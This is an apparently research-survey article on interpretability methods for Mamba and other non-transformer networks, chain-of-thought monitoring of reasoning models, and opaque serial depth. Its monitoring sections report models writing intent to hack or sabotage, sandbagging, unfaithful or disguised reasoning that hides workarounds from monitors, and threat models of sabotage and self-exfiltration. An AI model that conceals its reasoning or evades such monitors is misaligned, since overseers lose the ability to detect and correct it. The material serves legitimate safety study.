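Labels such as "name mover" describe what a head attends to and what it copies, so they have no direct meaning in a layer without heads. They also don't carry over reliably between transformers. The same study found that OLMo relies mainly on late heads that attend to the subject, while in OLMoE the name movers determine which name comes first. *Test, then Route* (2026) found that the strongest name mover in Gemma-3-4B recovered only 0.27 of the difference between prompts.

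Attribution graphs, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, map the circuit for a single prompt. The method replaces the MLPs with transcoders, relatives of sparse autoencoders that reproduce an MLP's output from a few active features. It then holds the attention patterns and the rescaling factors fixed at their values for that prompt. This makes the effect of one feature on another linear, so the software can calculate it directly. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph shows what a head carried but not why it attended where it did. This is a serious gap for the indirect-object circuit, because the S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) addresses this gap with circuits whose connections are the signals that drive attention, which ties the method even more closely to attention heads.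 Barez and colleagues also warn that transcoders only approximate the model, so a mechanism missing from the approximation could still be present in the model.

### Finding and editing facts in Mamba

Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, compared Mamba with Pythia, both at 2.8 billion parameters. Patching needed no change in principle. They ran a prompt such as "Michael Jordan professionally played", replaced Jordan with Pelé for the corrupted run, and measured how far each clean activation restored the probability of "basketball". Across 400 facts, two places in the residual stream had the strongest effects: the last token of the subject's name in the early and middle layers, and the last token of the prompt in the late layers. Earlier studies had found the same two places in GPT models.

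Pythia and Mamba matched less closely inside the layers. In Pythia, MLP outputs mattered at the subject's name and not at the end of the prompt, which suggests that the MLPs look up the fact. The original Mamba has no MLPs, and the only component that mattered mainly at the name was a gate with very weak effects.

That left the question of which weights to change in order to edit a fact. ROME, or Rank-One Model Editing, treats one MLP matrix $W$ in a transformer as a memory that turns keys into values. To make the model answer that Emmanuel Macron is the president of England, it works out a key $k_*$ for Macron and a value $v_*$ that produces the new answer, then adds a simple matrix $\Delta$ so that

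$$(W + \Delta)\,k_* \approx v_*$$

Sharma and colleagues tried this on three matrices in every layer of Mamba, using 2,000 facts. Edits to any of the three could work across a range of early and middle layers, and edits to the matrix that produces a layer's output worked best overall. These edits usually still worked when the wording changed and didn't affect similar facts. They aren't strong evidence about where Mamba stores its facts, because earlier work on transformers found that the best places to edit are not always the ones that patching identifies.

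The researchers also replaced the model's step from subject to answer with a linear formula. In Mamba, the formula gave the right answer more than half the time for 10 of 26 kinds of fact, compared with 11 in Pythia.

Sharma and colleagues suspect that the two models are alike because both process text from left to right and can't recognize a name until its end. If so, the pattern comes from the order of processing and has little to do with attention, so a text diffusion model might not share it. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) disputes the idea that a fact has one location even in transformers.

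### The indirect-object task in Mamba

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, looked for a circuit in a 48-layer Mamba with 370 million parameters. The model gets about 96% of their prompts right. The prompts have three names. In one, Isaac, Lucas and Lauren go to an office, and the model has to complete "Lauren and Isaac gave a necklace to" with "Lucas".

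Patching pointed to layers 0 and 39. The researchers then tested which layers have to move information between words, which attention does in a transformer. They blocked this movement in every layer and restored it one layer at a time until accuracy reached about 90%. Layer 39 was always restored first. Layer 15 was also needed every time, but 82% of the resulting sets of layers did not include layer 0.

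A Mamba layer moves information between tokens through its recurrent state and through a short convolution that mixes each token with the few just before it. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso patched the convolution one offset at a time and found that layer 39 shifts each name one position forward before the state stores it, though they couldn't say why. They used this shift to change the model's answer. At the position after a name, they subtracted the average activation for that name and added the average for another, which switched the answer more than 95% of the time. The first three name positions were interchangeable, but the fourth and fifth, where names appear for the second time, were much less so, which means some earlier layer must already have treated the repeats differently.

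The logic of patching and two automatic search tools carried over. The researchers needed a new list of places to intervene, including the separate offsets of the convolution, and they modified one of the search tools to score each token position separately. Its results suggested that layer 39's output matters almost entirely at the last token. Cutting the layer's connections at all other positions lowered the circuit's accuracy only from 85.2% to 83.8%. The circuit is still much less complete than the one in GPT-2, since it leaves out what moves between words before layer 39 and how later layers turn that layer's output into a name.

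Later work also suggests that the convolution is important. In *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026), a one-layer Mamba learned to look up values by their keys with perfect accuracy, even without its gate or the activation function that follows the convolution. Without the convolution, accuracy fell to about 0.06, roughly what guessing among the 16 values in the prompt would give.

Researchers have also patched the recurrent state. *Towards Universality* (2024) studied induction in Mamba. In induction, a model that has seen A followed by B predicts B when A appears again. Patching the state at layer 17 hurt the prediction most, with a weaker effect at layer 20 and little elsewhere. A circuit that covered only the residual stream would leave out the recurrent state. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, found that Mamba's states often reveal intermediate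 concepts that the residual stream does not.

A successful patch doesn't prove that a circuit is the only one that produces a behavior. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) examined why Mamba-2's gates respond so strongly to boundary tokens such as line breaks, and found that more than one set of components could explain the effect. The backup route in Pythia, a transformer, raises the same problem, so recurrence isn't the cause.

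### Hidden attention and frozen gates

Unrolling Mamba's recurrent update gives something that looks like an attention pattern. Leaving out the direct path from input to output, the result at token $q$ is

$$y_q = \sum_{k \le q} M_{q,k}\, x_k, \qquad M_{q,k} = C_q \left(\prod_{i=k+1}^{q} A_i\right) B_k$$

so $M_{q,k}$ measures how much token $k$ contributes at token $q$. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf called this Mamba's hidden attention in 2024, and Sieber and colleagues derive an equivalent matrix in their common framework. Unlike attention weights, the entries don't have to be positive or add up to one. The original Mamba also has a separate matrix for every channel, which comes to more than 300,000 in the 2.8-billion-parameter model, so nobody is going to look through them by eye.

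The matrix also describes only part of the layer. Sharma and colleagues tried to knock out the route between two tokens by subtracting the matching contribution, but the model could often still use information from the blocked token. The convolution had already copied that information into the next three tokens, and the nonlinear step after it makes the copies hard to remove. They instead blocked all information flowing from a token to any later token, which is a much less precise experiment. In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues later adapted knock-out to Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 and found that some patterns of information flow vary between Mamba models.

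*MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) builds on layer-wise relevance propagation, a 2015 method that divides a model's output score among its inputs. The method works backward through the network, and the shares, called relevance, should add up to the same total at every layer. In the simplest version, the relevance of an input $x$ is $x \cdot \partial f/\partial x$, where $f$ is the output score. The researchers found three places in Mamba where the total changes: the activation function, the recurrent update, and the gate that multiplies the update's output.

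In the gate, for example, if $y = x \cdot x$, the derivative is $2x$, so the relevance of $x$ is $2x^2$, twice the output. The repair to the gate treats half of the product as a constant. The repair to the recurrent update treats $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ as constants even though they depend on the input. With all three repairs, the totals largely matched on the two smaller models the team checked, one for text and one for images. Overall, the explanations were much more faithful than those from the unrepaired version or from two methods that use hidden attention.

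Treating $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ as constants is very similar to how attribution graphs treat attention patterns. This suggests researchers could extend attribution graphs to recurrent layers, but the graphs would have the same limitation, because they wouldn't explain why the model stored one token and ignored another.

Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, show how much can depend on that. They gave two Mamba-2 models, with 7.3 and 8 billion parameters, a name followed by a phone book, and asked for the matching number. Marking the right entry with one extra word in front of it more than doubled the larger model's accuracy on long phone books. The researchers then copied the gate values, which control how strongly each layer writes a token to memory, from the marked run to the unmarked one. Doing this for only the ten digits of the phone number, each a single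 token, raised accuracy nearly to the marked level. Copying the values the other way removed the gain, and multiplying the gates at those tokens by a constant could push accuracy close to 100% or close to zero.

Yarden and colleagues also explained the failure. In the unmarked phone book, a token's activations don't clearly show that it belongs to the right entry until nearly ten layers in, and the gates lag several layers behind. By then, the token has already passed through some of the layers that should have stored the number. They reached this unusually complete diagnosis by patching a component that transformers don't have, in models about twenty times the size of Ensign and Garriga-Alonso's.

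### Circuits in networks that don't process text

Circuit research began in 2020 with InceptionV1, a convolutional image network. Chris Olah and colleagues found, for example, a neuron that detects cars by combining earlier neurons that detect windows above and wheels below. They could read this arrangement straight from the weights because a convolution connects neighboring positions in the same way for every image. In a transformer, the connections between positions depend on the input, so researchers need attention patterns. Mamba is in between because it always passes information forward through the same state, but its gates depend on the input.

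Planning is a harder test. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets, and one careless push can make the puzzle impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush et al., 2025) studied a recurrent convolutional network that had learned the game by trial and error. Probes on the network's state showed which way it planned to push boxes across each square, and changing the state could make it follow a different plan. Taufeeque and colleagues traced how a network of this kind builds its plans. Some channels in its state represent moves in a particular direction, and the convolution weights extend a path square by square, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.

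This is good evidence that circuit tracing doesn't need attention or text. It is weaker evidence about large models, because the network is tiny compared with language models and the researchers already knew what a plan looks like on a Sokoban board.

### How well the methods transfer

In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues write that at least a few interpretability techniques seem to transfer beyond transformers, and that researchers have adapted circuit analysis and fact editing to recurrent models "with varying success". They leave open which parts of the field depend on the architecture, and they say that earlier transformer studies have not addressed questions such as how to trace causal effects across state updates.

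This is probably too cautious for patching itself, which has worked on residual streams, convolutions, recurrent states and gates. The phone-book study traced an effect through state updates in some detail. Caution is more justified for everything researchers build on top of patching. Attention knock-out became less precise on Mamba, relevance propagation needed three repairs, and researchers had to work out the indirect-object circuit again almost from scratch. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2026) also found that models of different designs can do equally well on a task while their internals differ.

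The survey also describes a problem in models that still use attention. In a mixture-of-experts model, patching one activation can change which experts the later layers select. The measured effect then combines the activation's own contribution with that of the newly selected experts, and the two are hard to separate. Some of these models have 256 or more experts in a layer, which also gives researchers far more possible paths to search.

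## Monitoring written reasoning

A chain of thought is written in words, so a monitor can read it without access to the network's internal numbers, which probes and circuit tracing need. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes such a monitor as an automated system that reads a model's reasoning, together with other relevant information, and flags anything suspicious or potentially harmful. The developer can then block the response, replace it with a safer action or review it in more depth. In early experiments, the monitor was usually a less capable language model with written instructions and no special training.

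The method suits reasoning models because of how developers train them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes a chain of thought and then an answer, and the reward typically depends only on the answer. This doesn't directly penalize anything in the chain of thought, so the reasoning may include things the model has learned to keep out of its answers, such as an intent to cheat. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage" before doing so. Another model wrote that it was transferring money because a website had instructed it to.

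A monitor that sees only actions will miss some misbehavior. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, notes that highly destructive actions are usually incriminating enough to flag without reading the model's reasoning. Subtler misbehavior can look like an honest mistake. If a model does badly on a safety test, its actions won't show whether it lacked the ability or was sandbagging, meaning it underperformed on purpose.

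The benefit varies by model. In *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, AI agents tried to complete a hidden side task while a monitor tried to catch them. Access to GPT-5's reasoning raised the monitor's catch rate by more than 50 percentage points. The gain was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5, perhaps partly because METR had only summaries of that model's reasoning. Monitors also caught Claude Sonnet 4.5 very often without seeing any reasoning, which left less room for improvement.

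Companies can use both. OpenAI's monitor for Astra reads inputs, reasoning, actions and outputs together. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the lowest layer of the company's internal system. A model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation sit above the probes, and people respond to what these layers find.

### Two reasons to expect readable reasoning

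Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect a model's reasoning to appear in its text. Some tasks are too hard for the model to complete without writing things down (necessity), and models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to (propensity).

The necessity argument follows from how information moves through a transformer. Each layer builds on the one below it, and attention reaches only earlier positions, so information can move up through the layers and forward through the text, but never back down. A result from the top of the network can reach the bottom again only if the model writes a token and reads it on the next pass. If a task takes 500 steps, each depending on the previous one, and a 96-layer model can do one step per layer, the model has to pass intermediate results through the text at least five times. Korbak and colleagues compare the chain of thought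 to working memory. Researchers have since turned the limit on unwritten steps into a formal measure called opaque serial depth.

This shows only that the text contains information the model is using, not that anyone can understand it, since a model could in principle give ordinary words completely different meanings. In practice, models learn from pretraining to use language much as people do, and they mostly do so in their chain of thought.

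The necessity argument therefore depends on the generation loop allowing only limited computation between one readable token and the next, not on attention as such. The argument would be weaker for a model that reasons in vectors for many steps before it writes anything, even if the model kept attention in every layer. Whether people can read the written reasoning depends separately on pretraining on human text.

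A model's propensity to write out its reasoning comes from training rather than from the structure of the network. People explain their thinking in much of the text that models learn from, and further training can strengthen or weaken the habit of doing the same. A monitor that relies on this propensity can still catch misbehavior that would otherwise go unnoticed, but finding nothing suspicious is weak evidence that the model is behaving well.

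Even a model that must write down part of its reasoning may leave out the incriminating part. It is also unclear whether the most serious harms require long reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think many of them do, especially sabotage or a model secretly copying its own weights to another computer, because the model would have to plan these actions and take care to avoid detection. But as people trust AI systems with more high-stakes decisions, more of the harmful actions open to a system will need little reasoning.

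### How training can weaken the habit

Several kinds of training can make reasoning less readable without any change to the architecture. The most direct is to reward or punish the chain of thought itself, which a developer might do to make it shorter, fit a certain style or contain nothing offensive. Training for any of these goals pushes the model away from what it would have written just to solve the problem. Korbak and colleagues don't reject such training outright, because it could also teach models to reason in safer ways.

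Rewarding only the answer avoids this problem, but then nothing in the reward keeps the reasoning in clear English unless clear English helps the model get the right answer. Earlier research found that language models can drift away from legible English under this kind of training. The risk probably grows with the amount of reinforcement learning, because human writing then makes up a smaller share of the model's training.

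Training can also shape the reasoning indirectly. The same weights usually produce both the chain of thought and the final answer, so training the answer to look good may also make the reasoning look good. If human raters see the reasoning, it may influence their judgments, and a reward model trained on those judgments will pass that influence on to the model. Even using a monitor to find and fix loopholes in training tasks could gradually favor models whose reasoning the monitor doesn't flag.

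Developers have applied some of this pressure by accident, despite intending to leave the reasoning alone. According to *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* by Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, language models that helped set the rewards for some recent OpenAI models could see the chains of thought they were supposed to ignore. Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences. Anthropic made a similar mistake with several Claude models.

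### Unfaithful reasoning can still be informative

Critics of this kind of monitoring point out that chains of thought are often unfaithful: they don't accurately describe how the model reached its answer. In a typical experiment, researchers add a hint to a question and find that the model uses the hint, but its chain of thought gives a different justification for the answer.

Korbak and colleagues accept that chains of thought are incomplete but argue that a monitor doesn't need a complete account. Researchers learn from the activations at a single layer, even though these don't capture a model's whole reasoning process either. A chain of thought that omits one influence on an answer may still reveal a plan to cheat.

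They also argue that the standard experiments don't separate necessity from propensity. Most use simple questions that a model can often answer without writing out its reasoning, so its explanation may have played no part in producing the answer. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Scott Emmons and colleagues repeated earlier experiments on unfaithfulness but made the bad behavior difficult enough that the models had to work through it in writing. The models' reasoning then revealed the behavior.

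This answers the objection well, but only for hard tasks. The answer is also temporary, because a task that one model can't do without writing out its reasoning may be easy for its successor.

### How to score monitorability

Testing whether a chain of thought is faithful is difficult because nobody has a full record of the model's real reasoning to compare it with. Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Monitorability*, instead ask whether a monitor can correctly answer a specific question about what the model did. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes the suite, which has 13 evaluations in 24 environments. They fall into three types:

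- **Intervention.** The researchers change something in the model's environment, for example by adding a hint. The monitor has to tell whether the change influenced the answer.
- **Process.** The task has only a few valid solutions, such as a math problem that requires one of a few theorems. The monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- **Outcome property.** The researchers can reliably measure something about the result, such as whether code exploits a flaw in its tests. The monitor has to predict that property.

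The score combines the true positive rate (TPR), the share of real cases that the monitor catches, with the true negative rate (TNR), the share of innocent cases that it correctly leaves alone:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \mathrm{TPR} \times \mathrm{TNR}$$

A monitor that catches 90% of real cases and clears 80% of innocent ones scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero because it clears no innocent cases, and one that flags cases at random has an expected score of at most 0.25.

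In intervention tests, a hint can seem to have changed an answer that would have changed anyway, because a model's answers vary from one run to the next. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released most of the datasets, along with a filtering method that makes the scores less sensitive to this variation.

In the original tests, models were generally easier to monitor when they wrote longer chains of thought, and monitors that could read the reasoning did much better than those that saw only actions and outputs. None of the three types of test relies on layers or attention, so researchers could run them on any system that produces something for a monitor to read, which makes them useful for comparing architectures. But the score depends on the monitor as well as the model, so a monitor that misreads an unfamiliar style of reasoning will make a new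 system look worse than it is.

### The drop in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI ran these tests on Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor for both. Astra scored lower at most lengths of reasoning, both when the monitor saw only the chain of thought and when it could see everything. Astra scored higher when the monitor saw only actions and outputs.

Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote less. Its chains of thought were shorter, more of them were empty or nearly so, and they often left out the evidence the monitor needed. When OpenAI compared chains of thought of the same length, the gap was smaller for longer ones, and in three of the environments it largely closed.

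In two other tests, the researchers' changes shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. One tests destructive actions, and the other uses health questions that include a patient's opinion. This is the unfaithfulness that critics describe, and longer reasoning did not remove it.

On a set of impossible coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol tended to openly describe its workarounds as bypassing a constraint, while Astra often described the same sort of workaround as ordinary code organization. This makes Astra's reasoning harder to interpret, though OpenAI doesn't consider it proof of deliberate concealment.

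Some of the score differences are weak evidence about either model. When the researchers reviewed one test by hand, they found that most of the monitor's misses came from disagreements between the monitor and the grader about what counted as permission. Astra's better scores with actions alone also reflect greater openness only partly. On some tests its answers were more open about what had influenced them, but on another the monitor caught it more often because it was worse at hiding a violation.

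The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, also examined Astra's reasoning before the release. Its researchers could generally understand the text, although Astra wrote in a more compressed style than earlier models and used more phrases whose meaning was unclear. They found preliminary evidence that Astra's reasoning became less legible late in long tasks.

Outside users normally get summaries of Astra's reasoning, but AISI found that up to 80% of these summaries were missing on long simulated cybersecurity tasks. A monitor can't use a readable chain of thought that it doesn't receive, and whether it receives one depends on how the company deploys its model, not on the network.

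### Solving problems without writing anything

A shorter chain of thought matters less for monitoring if the model still has to write down anything difficult. To find out how much a model can do without written reasoning, researchers make it answer immediately and test it on increasingly hard problems. They express the result as a time horizon, which is how long a person would need to solve problems that the model gets right 50% of the time.

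Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 had a time horizon of about three minutes, and the horizon of frontier models had doubled roughly every year since 2019. So the set of tasks that require written reasoning had been shrinking at a fairly steady pace for years.

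Astra was well above that trend. The system card gives AISI's estimate for competition math as 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. A rise of that size would take about three years at one doubling a year. AISI warned that the estimate might be too high because Astra could have seen some of the problems in training.

In December 2026, AISI published a wider set of results in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), which reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news story about the report, Astra solved, without writing out its working, problems that would take a strong math-competition student about 40 minutes. No model that AISI had tested earlier got beyond about 6 minutes. These times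 are estimates of how hard the problems are for people, and Astra answers them far faster.

The results come from competition problems, which are short and self-contained, so they don't mean that Astra can do 40 minutes of any kind of human work without writing. An agent that sabotages a large software project would have to find its way around an unfamiliar system and react to what it found. AISI had not completed tests of Astra's monitorability as an agent when OpenAI published the system card.

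OpenAI saw the same change in its own tests, including on tasks that required an immediate number and so left Astra no room to write out its working. OpenAI doesn't plan to offer customers a version of Astra with reasoning switched off, but that doesn't restore the necessity argument, because a model that can write out its reasoning may still write very little. The argument still holds for tasks that Astra can't do without written reasoning. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning for those tasks inside unrelated text.

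### Control over the chain of thought

The other warning sign is controllability, or how well a model can follow instructions about what its chain of thought should look like. If it can change its written reasoning on request and still get the right answer, the text is less reliable evidence of how it reached that answer.

OpenAI measures this with more than 13,000 tasks. Each pairs an ordinary benchmark question with an instruction about the reasoning, such as writing only in lowercase or avoiding certain words. One question asked for the name of a historical official, and the instruction was to think about anything except the question. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk in its reasoning and then answered correctly. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol discussed the question anyway.

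Longer reasoning is harder to control, so OpenAI compares chains of thought of similar length. AISI's percentages are higher because it uses a different test.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions followed in chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Instructions followed (AISI) | Not given | 48% | 93% |
| Time horizon on competition math without written reasoning (AISI, September) | Not given | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

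These tests measure ability and don't show how often a model changes its reasoning without being asked. Recent models still struggle to follow an instruction over tens of thousands of words, according to 凤凰网.

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models had little control over their chains of thought and that more training after pretraining reduced it further. That result was encouraging, but the trend reversed six months later in Astra, whose control increased during reinforcement learning.

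### What is driving the change

*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI, provides the broadest evidence on causes. It examines the effects of pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and data generated by other models. It uses two proxies for monitorability, a model's ability to solve problems without a chain of thought and its control over what the chain of thought contains. A higher score on either suggests that the model will be harder to monitor.

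Better pretraining raised the first proxy. The study measured the quality of pretraining by perplexity, which shows how poorly a model predicts text. For a text of $N$ tokens, it is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

where $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability the model gave to each token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Models with lower perplexity after pretraining could do more without written reasoning.

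This is a problem for the necessity argument, because the purpose of pretraining is to lower perplexity. Even if the limit on steps between tokens stays the same, a better model can probably do more within it. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of a link between models' perplexity and their time horizons without written reasoning, and calls on all the leading labs to publish this relationship for their own models.

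Some changes to the architecture also improved reasoning without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase control over the chain of thought. Wang, Low and colleagues call both proxies imperfect but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. Architecture is only one of the four factors they studied, so keeping the transformer would not be enough to keep its reasoning readable.

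How much architecture contributed to Astra's decline is in dispute. Astra is reportedly at least partly a looped transformer, which would let it do more computation before each token. OpenAI says in its system card that it is "quite confident" that architectural changes don't explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning, and fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought. It also notes that this control rose together with the ability to solve problems without writing out reasoning.

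*Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, argues that greater capability can't be the whole explanation. Its author would have expected a time horizon of 5 to 9 minutes from Astra's general abilities, but AISI measured 30.9. The commentary suggests the looping as another possible cause, though OpenAI believes its effect is minimal, along with pretraining data that now includes many descriptions of how AI companies monitor chains of thought.

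The essay is right that something remains to be explained, though the gap would be smaller if Astra had seen some of the test problems before. OpenAI's denial in the system card covers only greater control, which the company says architecture does not explain. It does not cover the separate jump in solving problems without writing, where looping would probably matter most. OpenAI's own November study found that some architectural changes do improve that ability. Nothing published so far separates the contribution of looping from that of better pretraining.

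### Can training restore readable reasoning?

OpenAI says it will not accept a further decline beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that its models are aligned. It is looking into activation monitoring as an alternative, and into training that encourages readable reasoning without teaching models to hide things.

Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, tried a version of that training. They added a stage that rewards a model when its chain of thought $C$ is informative about its own output $Y$, as measured by their mutual information:

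$$I(C;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid C)$$

$H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the output before anyone reads the reasoning, and $H(Y \mid C)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterward. A chain of thought that would fit any answer equally well gets no reward. Computing the reward requires no labels or monitor, so the model isn't learning to satisfy a particular monitor.

The researchers tested the training method on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor after earlier training. One had learned to compress its reasoning, another had learned to obscure it from a monitor, and the third had trained on synthetic documents. Monitorability improved in all three. In models that did not have this problem, the method made it easier for monitors and probes to predict unsafe responses, and the chain of thought became more relevant to the final answer.

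This is promising for propensity, since it suggests that developers can restore a habit that other training has eroded. It helps much less with necessity, because a model that can solve a 40-minute problem without writing will still be able to after this training. A monitor would therefore be relying on the model to keep writing its reasoning down.

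## Measuring how much a design can compute without writing it down

A model's design limits how many computing steps it can take in a row before it produces the next token, no matter how well it is trained. Anyone who knows the design can estimate that limit before training starts. At Google DeepMind, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) estimated it for several designs in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a system can do without producing a readable intermediate result. A system with low opaque serial depth has to write something down during any long chain of reasoning, which is what the necessity argument requires.

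### Counting steps in a circuit

Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure depth using circuit depth, a measure from the theory of computation. They don't count layers because it isn't clear what counts as one. A rescaling step might or might not be a layer, and an attention layer does more steps in a row than a single matrix multiplication.

A circuit here is a diagram of simple operations. Each operation either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function such as ReLU to one number. The depth is the number of operations on the longest path from an input to an output. Operations that can happen at the same time don't add to each other's depth, so a network can perform a very large number of operations and still be shallow.

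A circuit can add four numbers in two steps by adding two pairs at the same time and then adding the two results. In general, adding $n$ numbers takes $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ steps, where the brackets mean rounding up, so doubling $n$ adds only one step.

The paper works through a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. In the first hidden layer, each neuron multiplies the input by a weight and applies ReLU, which takes two steps. In the second, each neuron multiplies four inputs by weights (one step), adds the four products (two steps) and applies ReLU (one step). The output neuron multiplies and adds but has no ReLU. The depth is therefore

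$$(1+1) + (1+2+1) + (1+2) = 9$$

The same function can have many circuits, so the formal definition takes the shallowest one:

$$\mathrm{Depth}(f) = \min_{C}\ \max_{P \in C}\ \mathrm{Length}(P)$$

Here $C$ is any circuit that computes the function $f$, and $P$ is a path through it. The definition limits the size of the circuit relative to the number of parameters in the network. Without that limit, a lookup table with an entry for every possible input would count as a shallow circuit. Finding the shallowest circuit for a real network is probably intractable, so researchers write down one circuit that works and count its steps. The published figures are therefore upper bounds.

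To measure opaque serial depth, Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat the whole system as a single circuit, including the loop that feeds each token back in. They mark the points that people can read, such as the tokens, and measure the longest path that avoids them. In an ordinary language model, every such path ends at the next token, so the opaque serial depth is the depth of one pass through the network, however long the chain of thought is.

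Depth should matter for safety because some tasks seem to need it. Under widely believed conjectures, ordinary computers can efficiently solve some problems that no shallow circuit of reasonable size can solve. One is planning in a Markov decision process, a standard model of choosing actions whose results are partly random. A shallow network would probably struggle to do much of this planning before writing something down.

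### The depth of Gemma 3

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds by hand for Gemma 3, Google's family of open transformers:

| Model | Layers | Upper bound on depth at maximum text length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

In the smallest model, 22 of the 26 layers attend only to the most recent 512 tokens, and each of these has a depth of 169. The other four attend to the whole text, so each has a depth of $151 + 2\log_2 T$, where $T$ is the number of tokens. Reading in the token and choosing the next one add 48 steps. The total depth is $4{,}370 + 8\log_2 T$, or 4,490 at the model's maximum of 32,768 tokens.

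The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but is only 2.6 times as deep. Depth depends mostly on the number of layers, because wider layers only make the sums longer, and longer sums add little depth.

The team also released a program that computes an upper bound from a model's code in a few seconds. Its figures for Gemma 3 are about 28% higher than the hand calculations because it misses some shortcuts. The program doesn't need a trained model, so a developer can compare designs before training any of them.

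Brown-Cohen and colleagues ran the program on a mixture-of-experts model with 91 billion parameters, about 11 billion of them active for each token. It gave a depth of 4,096, against 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, and they conclude that mixture-of-experts models are likely to be shallower than dense ones. This makes sense because experts run in parallel, so adding more barely lengthens any path. But the comparison exaggerates the effect, since the mixture-of-experts model had only 28 layers and processed only 512 tokens. With 48 layers, as in Gemma 3 12B, its depth would have been about 7,000.

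### How depth grows in other designs

Exact figures require a finished design, but we can work out how depth grows for a whole class of designs. In the formulas below, $L$ is the number of layers, $D$ is the width (the length of the vector at each token) and $T$ is the number of tokens. $T_{\mathrm{cot}}$ is the number of reasoning steps the model carries out in vectors. $O(\cdot)$ means that depth grows no faster than the expression in brackets, apart from a constant factor.

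| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Transformer that writes its reasoning | $O(L(\log T + \log D))$ |
| Recurrent network that writes its reasoning | $O((L + T)\log D)$ |
| Transformer that reasons in vectors | $O(L\,T_{\mathrm{cot}}(\log T + \log D))$ |
| Model with persistent unreadable memory | No limit in terms of $L$, $T$ and $D$ |

In a transformer, each layer contains sums over the width $D$, which take $\log D$ steps, and sums over the $T$ tokens, which take $\log T$ steps. A path has to go through all $L$ layers, so the total number of steps is $L$ times the number in one layer. The length of the text has very little effect on this total because it enters only through $\log T$.

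In a recurrent network, a path can also move sideways, from the state at one token to the state at the next. It can go up at most $L$ times and sideways at most $T$ times, and each move adds about $\log D$ steps. In a long text, most of the moves can be sideways. In a 60-layer model that reads 131,072 tokens, a path can go up at most 60 times but sideways more than 100,000 times.

A model that reasons in vectors feeds the result of one pass into the next without turning it into a token. If nobody can read those vectors, the unreadable computation runs through every pass, so its depth is the depth of one pass multiplied by the number of reasoning steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether people could read the vectors, for example with a logit lens.

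Persistent memory removes even that limit. A model could read a stored vector, update it and save it in each session, so a path of computation could run through every past session.

### Which points count as readable

All these results depend on which points count as readable. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter rule that people can apply before training. Redwood Research published the first version in September 2026, and the paper followed in November.

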